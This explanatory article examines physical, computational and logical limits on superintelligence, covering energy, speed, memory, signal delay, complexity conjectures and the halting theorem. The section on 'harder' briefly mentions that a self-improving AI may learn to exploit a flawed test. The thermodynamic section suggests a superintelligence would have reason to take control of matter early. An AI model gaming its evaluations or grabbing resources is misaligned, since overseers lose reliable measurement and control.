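# Physical, computational and philosophical limits on superintelligence

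## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It would still have to obey physics and logic, use energy and time to compute, and learn about the world by observing it. These constraints limit some tasks more than others. For example, a system that could enclose the Sun in a swarm of solar collectors might still be unable to explain why anything exists at all.

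Whether explaining why anything exists could be harder than enclosing the Sun depends on what "harder" means, which limits bind a superintelligence, and how sure anyone can be of those limits. Enclosing the Sun would take more material and energy than humanity has ever handled, while people have thought about why anything exists for a few thousand years using very little of either.

### Superintelligence and the two tasks

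*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a high bar for superintelligence. It compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited access to future tools they could build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. The system also has to be faster than the experts, by a factor of perhaps ten or more.

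The definition requires breadth as much as a high level of performance. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fall outside it because each is superhuman in only one domain. Today's general models fall outside it too, though they have improved greatly in parts of mathematics. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, in November 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. A superintelligence would have to perform at that level on virtually everything, but a collective of millions of copies would count as one system.

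All of this sets a minimum for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues place "universal AI" at the upper end of the scale. It is a mathematical ideal of an agent that earns the highest average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run that agent exactly, and real systems can only approximate it from below. Superintelligence covers the range between the minimum and universal AI, and much of the disagreement about limits concerns how far into that range a physical machine could get.

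A Dyson sphere is a structure, in practice a swarm of separate collectors, that captures most of a star's light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for the waste heat of civilisations that had built such a structure.

A question about being concerns what exists, why anything exists, or why there is conscious experience. "Why is there a Sun?" has an ordinary answer from astronomy: a cloud of gas collapsed under its own gravity about 4.6 billion years ago. Every answer of that type leaves open the question about being, which in this case is why there were any gas, gravity or laws at all. Some philosophers reply that this is a brute fact, meaning it has no further explanation, but it is disputed whether that reply counts as an answer.

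### Some terms from the theory of computation

A bit is the unit of information, the amount needed to tell which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Any physical thing with two distinguishable states can store one bit, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output.

To prove something about every algorithm, mathematicians need a precise model of a machine that runs algorithms. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. This simple machine can carry out every algorithm that anyone has devised. A modern data centre is much faster, but a Turing machine with enough time could solve every problem that the data centre can.

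A decision problem is a class of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input, such as "does this Sudoku grid have a solution?" asked of every grid of every size. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. A problem can therefore be difficult in the computer scientist's sense only if one algorithm has to handle infinitely many inputs. A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers correctly in every case, and intractable if it is solvable in principle but only with more steps than any physical computer could perform.

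Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows by about one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, each year. They multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round 11.25 down to ten. At that pace, effective compute would grow by ten orders of magnitude in a decade, a factor of ten billion. How much this helps depends greatly on the purpose. A program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices must check 2ⁿ cases, so ten billion times the compute lets it handle only about 33 more choices.

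### Six kinds of limit, and how firm they are

Genewein and colleagues reject the idea that a superintelligence would be all-knowing or all-powerful, and sort the fundamental limits on it into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the Landauer limit, the least heat released when one bit is erased (kT ln 2); Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation; the Bekenstein bound on the information in a finite space with finite energy |
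| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace run at the world's own pace, as with weather, organisms and economies |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some arrangements of matter, and building the rest takes time and resources |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict both prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems need too many steps, at least in the worst case, meaning on the hardest input of a given size |
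| Logic | Some questions have no general algorithm, and some mathematical statements have no proof within a given system |

The same authors caution that the limits on their list do not readily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Elsewhere they include Dyson spheres among the feats that nobody should take for granted. Each feat needs its own calculation, because the speed of light does not determine how many years a Dyson sphere's swarm of collectors would take to build, and a theorem about all possible programs does not identify which question a given machine will fail to answer.

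The six kinds of limit also differ in how certain they are. A few are proved. Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, and no future hardware or ingenuity will change that. But a proved limit can rule out less than it seems to. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post on self-improving AI, points out that the theorem doesn't apply to a program that may answer "don't know", and that engineers can keep making such programs more precise. An AI trying to improve its own code needs to analyse that code, which is a much smaller job than analysing every possible program.

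The theorem is the most secure limit on the list, but it applies to real machines only if no physical process can compute what a Turing machine cannot. The forum post counts this as a hard limit. Genewein and colleagues more carefully call it a widely accepted conjecture, and note the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve physics that no algorithm can reproduce.

Other limits follow from accepted physics. The speed-of-light limit comes from relativity and the Landauer limit from thermodynamics, and a superintelligence could break them only if these well-tested theories are wrong. The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erases less can release less heat. The limits set by real time, manipulation and ignorance also have a basis in physics, but how much they slow a particular project depends on practical matters such as how good its simulations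 are.

The conjectured limits are the least secure, and most of them come from complexity theory. The best known is the claim that P does not equal NP. Roughly, P contains the decision problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Basu and Sabin illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check, but nobody has published a proof.

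A stronger conjecture of this type, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables (or their negations) by "or". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers then derived many other limits from this hypothesis. OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows only as n log log n / √(log n), which is below cn for every positive c once n is large enough. Anthropic followed with its own refutation, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

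Specialists had relied for a quarter of a century on a limit that turned out not to exist, but the practical change is slight. If the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound is one and the logarithms are base two, the exponent shrinks to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and that the limits derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

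The news in November went the other way. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, a limit conjectured in the 1970s. A day later OpenAI proved that the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers must grow as n to the power 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was n², barely more than the effort of reading the tables. Within a month, experts had turned out to be wrong about both the existence of one limit and the absence of another. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had put the chance that P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the October result and raised it to 96% after the algebraic one. Those small changes seem about right. Conjectured limits deserve weight, but an argument that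 a superintelligence could never do something is only as strong as the weakest conjecture it uses.

### Four meanings of "harder"

One task can be harder than another because it takes more energy and matter, measured in joules and kilograms. By this measure, building a Dyson sphere is far harder than anything a philosopher or mathematician has attempted. The relevant limits are those of physics and manipulation.

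A harder problem can also take more computing steps. A Sudoku that fits on a sheet of paper may still be too large for any computer to solve by trying every possibility. The relevant measure is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Worst-case figures can mislead because, as Genewein and colleagues remark, approximate solutions often work well in practice with far less computation than the worst case.

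A lack of evidence can also limit a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. This thought experiment combines two shortages, because the model would lack concepts such as calculus as well as observations. Even a machine with the right concepts would need observations, though. It can propose new physical laws at digital speed, but to confirm one it has to wait for chemicals to react, organisms to grow or telescopes to collect light. More thinking will not settle which of two theories is right if the observations that would decide between them are out of reach.

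The last meaning is about recognizing success. A task is checkable if an agreed and practical test can show that someone has done it. A Sudoku solution is easy to check. So is a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A Dyson sphere is checkable too, since anyone with a suitable instrument can measure how much starlight still gets out. There is no generally agreed test for a proposed answer to why anything exists. AI research faces the same difficulty in what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence well above the human level, and an AI that improves itself against a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaws.

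A problem can be hard in one of these four ways and easy in another. Breaking a good cipher takes little matter, and the result is trivial to check, but it may take an impossible number of steps. A forecast of the weather on a given day next year is also trivial to check, by waiting, but the forecaster lacks the evidence to make it. So one can consistently hold that a Dyson sphere is harder than a question about being because it takes more energy and matter, and that the question is harder because we lack evidence or a way to test an answer. More power plants help when energy is short, and more chips help when a problem takes too many steps. It is much less clear what would help when there is no test. From here on, "harder" always means harder in one of these four ways.

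There are three broad positions on how far these limits would constrain a superintelligence. The first is that there is no ceiling, so a system with the right knowledge could achieve anything the laws of physics permit. The second is that a ceiling exists but lies very far above human ability. Genewein and colleagues lean this way, judging a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely. The third is that the ceiling is close to human level, for instance because systems that learn from human concepts might never form fundamentally new ones.

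## Physical limits on energy, speed, memory and distance

Every computer is a physical object, so thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and relativity apply to a superintelligence whatever software it runs. They set a minimum on the heat it releases when it erases information, and maximums on how many steps it can take per second, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange results. Physicists can calculate these limits without knowing the design of future hardware. Most of the resulting numbers are enormous, and the limit closest to present technology, the one on heat, applies only to some kinds of computation.

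### The least heat from erasing a bit

The Landauer limit follows from the entropy of a single bit. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. A system with W equally likely arrangements has entropy S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state and reduces the entropy to k ln 1, which is zero.

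By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system does not fall on average. The cell has lost k ln 2, so its surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. That increase has to be k ln 2 or more, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this result in 1961. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so a machine running on all of its light at 300 K could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. At 150 K, it could erase twice as many.

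In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains the same limit by tracing where erased information goes. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so information cannot disappear. A computer can move a bit to another part of its memory, but to erase the bit it has to transfer the information to something that nobody keeps track of, such as the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The same reasoning covers every operation whose inputs cannot be determined from its result. AND, for example, returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs.

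A few philosophers of physics, including John Norton, have objected that the usual derivations are circular or rest on faulty assumptions. Most physicists accept the limit as a consequence of the second law, and experiments now support it directly.

### Measuring the limit

The heat from erasing one bit is so small that nobody measured it until 2012, when a team from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern did. *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), by team members Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, describes the experiment in full. The memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two traps. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left trap and 1 when it was in the right. At full laser power, the energy barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT, so the bead would hop across by chance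 only about once in 3,000 seconds.

To erase the bit, the team weakened the laser until the barrier fell to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left trap with a steadily growing force. Finally, they removed the force and restored the barrier. They followed the same procedure whether the bead began on the left or the right, as erasure requires. For each duration, they looked for the weakest force that moved the bead to the left at least 95% of the time, since a stronger one would only add heat. They repeated each version a few hundred times and calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's recorded path.

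Slower erasures released less heat. The heat above a fixed minimum was roughly inversely proportional to the duration of the push, and a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT. The team extrapolated to an infinitely slow push and got 0.72 kT. This differs from the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT by much less than the measurement error of 0.15 kT. The limit applies to the average over many runs. In some individual runs, random kicks from water molecules pushed the bead the right way, and it released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat.

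The minimum heat is lower when erasure is unreliable. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. Bérut and colleagues measured 0.26 kT when they used a push so weak that erasure worked only 80% of the time, compared with a minimum of 0.19 kT from the formula.

A bead in water is very unlike a computer component, so later experimenters tested other kinds of memory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports heat consistent with the limit, to within two standard deviations, in tiny magnets that might one day be used in real devices. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) found good agreement in a micromechanical system and confirmed that the heat varies with the error rate roughly as theory predicts. Other physicists have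 tested the limit on a single atom. The extra energy needed to erase quickly matters more for a computer than for a bead, because a computer cannot wait half a minute for each erasure. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines this extra energy for a memory with little friction.

### Computing without erasing

A logical step in a computer can release less than kT ln 2 of heat if it loses no information. Lloyd recounts that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every step must release at least that much. Reversible computing is the attempt to build computers entirely out of steps that lose no information.

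An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, while a Toffoli gate takes in three bits, X, Y and Z, and puts out three. It leaves X and Y alone and flips Z only if both X and Y are 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits, so the gate loses no information. If Z starts at 0, it ends up as X AND Y. With other input settings, the gate can perform NOT or copy a bit, and AND, NOT and copying are enough to build any logical circuit.

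But a long computation with such gates accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, published a solution. The machine first runs the computation forwards, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer onto blank memory. It then runs the computation backwards, one gate at a time, which returns the working memory to its original blank state. At the end the machine holds the input and the answer, and it has erased nothing.

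Running backwards can blank the memory without the usual heat because the input determines each intermediate result, so the machine still has all the information needed to undo them. This takes roughly twice as many steps and a good deal of extra memory. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) provides some direct evidence for the principle. It describes a test in which experimenters moved charge across a resistor without erasing known information, and the energy lost was much less than kT ln 2.

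Friction and errors keep the heat from reaching zero. A real device has to drive each step forwards at some finite speed, and Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that the resulting loss per gate is inversely proportional to the time the gate takes. Running at half speed therefore halves the frictional loss per step. But heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and if these errors happen at a constant rate, a slower machine has more of them per step. The combined loss per step is therefore lowest at some intermediate speed.

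Correcting an error also requires an erasure. The machine can use spare bits to find and correct a flipped bit, but this leaves a random record of the error that it must eventually erase. Lloyd calculates that a machine making ε errors per second must dissipate at least εkT ln 2 joules per second. Ignoring friction, a machine that made one error in every 10¹⁵ steps could therefore take about 10⁶² steps per second on the Sun's output at 300 K. For reversible machines, the Landauer limit restricts the number of errors and the amount of discarded data, while the number of steps can be far larger.

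Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive a minimum power for intelligence from the Landauer limit. An algorithm that performs N irreversible bit operations releases at least NkT ln 2 of heat. Perrier assumes that the algorithm's intelligence I, scored over a set of tasks, is at most αN for some constant α. The algorithm therefore uses at least kT ln 2 × I/α of energy. This bound depends on the assumption that I is at most αN, which Perrier defends by arguing that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memory, both of which are irreversible.

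But Bennett's method also works for a planning program, which can keep its rejected plans until it has copied out the chosen one, and then undo them. Perrier's assumption is more plausible for an agent that keeps observing the world, because its finite memory fills up and it has to clear old observations. The energy this takes grows with how much the agent observes, though, and the agent could think for a long time about each observation. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the link between intelligence and irreversible steps holds, and without that link there is no minimum energy.

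Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, and Lloyd reported that they released considerably less heat than conventional ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip designed to recover some of the energy its circuits use. The processors that run AI systems in 2026 still constantly discard information and release far more heat than the Landauer limit.

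### Energy and speed

A computer with little energy cannot change state quickly, even if it wastes none of that energy. This follows from a theorem that Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved about quantum systems. If a system's average energy above its lowest possible level is E, it needs a time of at least

t ≥ h/4E

to move from one state to another that a measurement could tell apart from it with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

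*Spacetime foam* (2008) includes a short proof of the theorem in an appendix. A quantum state is a sum of components, each with a definite energy Eₙ and a probability pₙ, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state at time t is the sum of pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h). The two states are perfectly distinguishable when the real and imaginary parts of this sum are both zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting x = 2πEₙt/h and averaging over the components shows that the real part is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus a multiple of the imaginary part, where E is the average energy. If both parts are zero, 4Et/h must be at least 1, which is the theorem.

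Equivalently, the theorem allows a machine with energy E at most 4E/h changes of state per second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule. The machine must have this energy but need not use it up. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total rate, because a processor with half the energy runs at half the speed.

The most energy that a mass m can supply is mc², where c is the speed of light. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann used this to propose a limit of mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, which relates energy to time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives the idea a sounder basis and sets the limit four times as high, at 4mc²/h, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram.

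According to Lloyd, a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could run at that rate only if all its matter had turned into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin. It could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine could only get rid of errors by radiating them from its surface, so to avoid overheating it would have to make fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's output.

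A kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, would perform far fewer operations. Lloyd estimates that it could manage 10⁴⁰ per second if each nucleus stored one bit and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic. Getting data in and out would be slow, since reading 10²³ bits through a channel that carries 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

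The theorem about changes of state is proved, but it does not establish the figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ on its own. It limits computation only if each useful step takes the machine to a state completely distinguishable from the one before. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described theoretical quantum computers whose steps become arbitrarily fast for a fixed average energy. He concluded that a limit on speed needs further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. Both of those limits have good support, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of the maximum.

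### Memory in a finite space

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of radius R that contains energy E:

number of bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where ħ is h/2π. Jacob Bekenstein arrived at it in the early 1980s by considering an object that falls into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the black hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, increases by an amount that depends on the energy it has swallowed. An object with too much entropy for its size and energy would make the total fall, in breach of the second law.

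For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, the best memory anyone has described, stores 2 × 10³¹ bits, about eleven orders of magnitude fewer. A superintelligence could raise its bound by becoming larger or more energetic. But the bound still means that any machine with finite size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states, and therefore finite memory, unlike a Turing machine with its endless tape.

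Compressing a machine lowers the bound in proportion to its radius. Lloyd considers the extreme case, in which the kilogram is compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and becomes a black hole. It would then reach the bound exactly and hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes. It would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not yet have, to know whether anyone could program such an object and read the answer from its radiation.

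The bound has been difficult to prove because, in quantum field theory, even empty space has infinite entropy near the edge of any region, so the quantities in the formula need careful definition. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that some simple definitions lead to violations. *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Casini, 2008) removes the infinities by subtracting the entropy and energy of empty space, and proves the resulting version. *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (2024) notes that a complete derivation of Bekenstein's original inequality was still missing, and proves a related inequality from first principles. *Relative entropy for λφ^4 in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives a version of the bound for one interacting quantum field. These doubts about the bound's exact form hardly matter for superintelligence, since plausible machines would be far below it.

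### Size and signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a large computer have to wait for signals from one another. A signal needs about 17 minutes to cross a sphere with a radius of one astronomical unit (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), which is about 300 million kilometres across. A round trip takes 33 minutes. A processor that takes a billion steps per second would complete about a trillion steps during one crossing.

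How much signal delay slows a computation depends on the task. A search through many independent possibilities slows very little, because each part of the machine can work alone and report at the end. A calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one gains nothing from distant processors. Lloyd divides the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time the computer takes to flip a bit. This ratio is about 10¹⁰ for the litre-sized machine, so even a computer that small would have to do most of its work in parallel.

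A machine that filled the inner solar system could therefore have a great deal of computing power without being a single mind in the way a person is. Its parts could share goals and memories, but each would have to act on information from distant parts that was minutes old. The machine would work more like an organisation whose members think very quickly but communicate slowly. It could still be a superintelligence, since a collective counts as one system, but the delay would make it harder for the parts to agree on anything that changed quickly.

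Cooling makes the problem worse. A machine has to radiate its waste heat from its surface, and a larger surface can do so at a lower temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use the standard formula for a black sphere of radius r that gives off power P. Ignoring the faint warmth of the surrounding space, its temperature is

T = (P/4πσr²)^¼,

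where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. With the Sun's output and a radius of one astronomical unit, the formula gives 394 K. Reaching 300 K takes a radius of 1.7 astronomical units. At 30 K the machine could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy, but its radius would have to be 172 astronomical units, and a signal would take two days to cross it. Each tenfold gain in erasures makes the delay a hundred times longer.

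### The whole observable universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the limit on speed to everything within the observable universe. The calculation ignores small numerical factors. If the universe has average density ρ and age t, light has had time to cross a volume of roughly c³t³, which contains energy ρc² × c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the greatest number of operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives the total:

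number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

Given the universe's density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and its age of about 10¹⁰ years, the total is roughly 10¹²⁰ operations. The same matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also hold information. Lloyd cautions that the figures for gravity are provisional, again because there is no quantum theory of gravity.

The estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations helps make the phrase "more steps than any physical computer could perform" concrete. If a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe had been checking combinations of yes-or-no choices since the Big Bang, one per operation, it would by now have checked every combination of about 398 choices, since 10¹²⁰ is a little less than 2³⁹⁹.

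### Computing in the far future

The limits so far apply to the rate of computation or to its total up to the present, so a machine with unlimited time might still complete an unlimited number of steps. Dyson (1979) argued in *Time Without End* that living things could think forever on a finite store of energy, provided that the universe keeps cooling and that thought depends on structure rather than on any particular material.

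Dyson supposed that a creature could move to a colder body, where all its processes would slow in proportion to the temperature T, without noticing any difference. At half the temperature, it would have thoughts half as often and use half as much energy on each, so it would need a quarter of the power. In general, its power use falls as T², while its rate of experience falls only as T.

Dyson recognised that below a certain temperature the creature could not get rid of its waste heat, because the heat that a cold body can radiate falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature. He proposed that the creature hibernate. It would think for a while, then sleep while its waste heat drained away, and the periods of sleep would grow longer and longer.

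This works if, over infinite time, total experience is infinite but total energy use is finite. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by Krauss and Starkman, sets out both calculations. If the temperature falls with time as t⁻ᵖ, and the fraction of time spent awake falls at the same rate, then the rate of experience is proportional to t⁻²ᵖ and the average power to t⁻³ᵖ. Total experience is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and total energy is finite if p is more than 1/3. With p = 0.4, for instance, the creature would have an endless series of thoughts on a finite supply of energy.

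Krauss and Starkman reject the scheme. Their simplest objection is that the expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating, which astronomers did not know in 1979. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, space will always contain faint radiation at a fixed temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A machine cannot stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. Every erasure would therefore require at least about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of erasures. Dyson later granted that everything is different in an accelerating universe.

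That objection would no longer apply if the energy of empty space faded away, so Krauss and Starkman add others that would still hold. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Any civilisation can also gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and has a finite number of distinct states. Even with reversible computing, a civilisation that had been through all of those states could only repeat itself or erase something to make room for new thoughts.

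The argument from finite memory seems the strongest, since it requires no assumptions about alarm clocks or how creatures adapt to cold. It does assume that thinking is computation and that endless new matter can't be brought in, though Krauss and Starkman concede that exotic gravitational effects might make that possible. They also say the question is more philosophical than practical, since the available energy could sustain life for more than 10⁵⁰ years. In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, they calculated that an observer in an accelerating universe could process only a finite amount of information in the future, comparable to Lloyd's estimate for the universe's past.

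If computing takes less energy in the cold, a civilisation with a fixed supply of energy might do best to save it until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that this might explain why nobody has seen any aliens, who may have gathered their resources early and become dormant. The sky is now at about 3 K and will reach its final temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years. One joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth would eventually power more computation than the observable universe could now.

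Sandberg and colleagues expect the real gain to be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling no longer reduces errors, because bits flip mainly through quantum tunnelling. A civilisation might therefore wake up at that temperature, after about 270 billion years, with a gain of a few hundred million. Computing at the final temperature would also be extremely slow. At 10⁻³⁰ K, a civilisation the size of a galactic supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy from erasing one bit.

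Bennett and colleagues replied that there is no reason to wait. In their view, erasing bits uses up order rather than energy, where order is the gap between a system's present entropy S and its maximum possible entropy S_max. A system can absorb the entropy of (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) erased bits, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot block of matter and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the resulting entropy into the cold block until both reach the same temperature, without sending any heat into space. An ideal process of this kind is reversible, so the civilisation loses nothing by running it now. Sandberg and colleagues assumed, in effect, that all the stored energy could do useful work and that the waste entropy could go only into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of matter at very different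 temperatures, and there are many other places to put the entropy.

Waiting would help only once the civilisation had brought all its matter to one temperature. It could then use the growing temperature difference between that matter and the cooling sky to perform extra erasures, in a number roughly inversely proportional to the sky's final temperature. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, it could use any spare matter to build large insulated boxes, fill them with background radiation, put its entropy there and still recover the benefit later. So waiting makes sense only for a civilisation that already controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the order in it.

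This reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarised the original argument fairly. But Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out much of what happens in an expanding universe, and a more realistic one might overturn both sides' conclusions. If the reply's argument holds, the number of bits a superintelligence could ever erase would depend mainly on how much matter it controlled. The cooling of the universe would then give it another reason to take control of matter early, even matter too uniform in temperature to supply any energy of its own.

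## Problems that no algorithm can solve

No computer can solve certain precisely stated problems, even with unlimited energy, time and memory. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case, and many later impossibility results follow from his proof.

### The halting theorem

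Suppose that someone had written a program H that solves the halting problem. H takes the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether P stops on x. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D, which works like this:

1. D takes the text of a program P.
2. D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

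Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program stops on any given input. H could then be used to build a program D that reads a program's text and does the opposite of what H predicts that program will do when given its own text. D is also a program, so it can be run on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof assumes nothing about H's complexity or speed, so it covers any program that a superintelligence could write.

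Half of the halting problem is easy, because a program can run P on x and report "stops" if P stops. This program never gives a wrong answer, but it gives no answer when P runs forever. If it instead answers "runs forever" at the start and corrects itself if P stops, it always ends up with the right answer, which makes the problem decidable in the limit. But an observer could not be sure that an answer of "runs forever" was final.

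### Gödel's and Rice's theorems

Kurt Gödel published the first incompleteness theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's result, but a version of it follows quickly from the halting theorem. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every proof. Suppose that a system T can express the statements "P stops on x" and "P never stops on x" for every program P and input x, and never proves a false one. A computer can generate all the proofs in T, shortest first, until it finds a proof of either statement. If T always contained such a proof, this search would solve the halting problem, which the halting theorem rules out. So for some program and input, T proves neither statement.

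If that program did stop, a record of its steps would prove that it stops, and any reasonably strong system can reproduce such a record. The program must therefore run forever, and "P never stops on x" is a true statement that T cannot prove. *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, a guide from the online research collaboration bbchallenge, gives the example of a machine that searches for a proof in T that it will itself never stop, and stops if it finds one. If it did stop, T would have proved something false. So the machine runs forever, and T cannot prove that it does.

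By Gödel's second theorem, if a system of this strength is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, it also cannot prove its own consistency.

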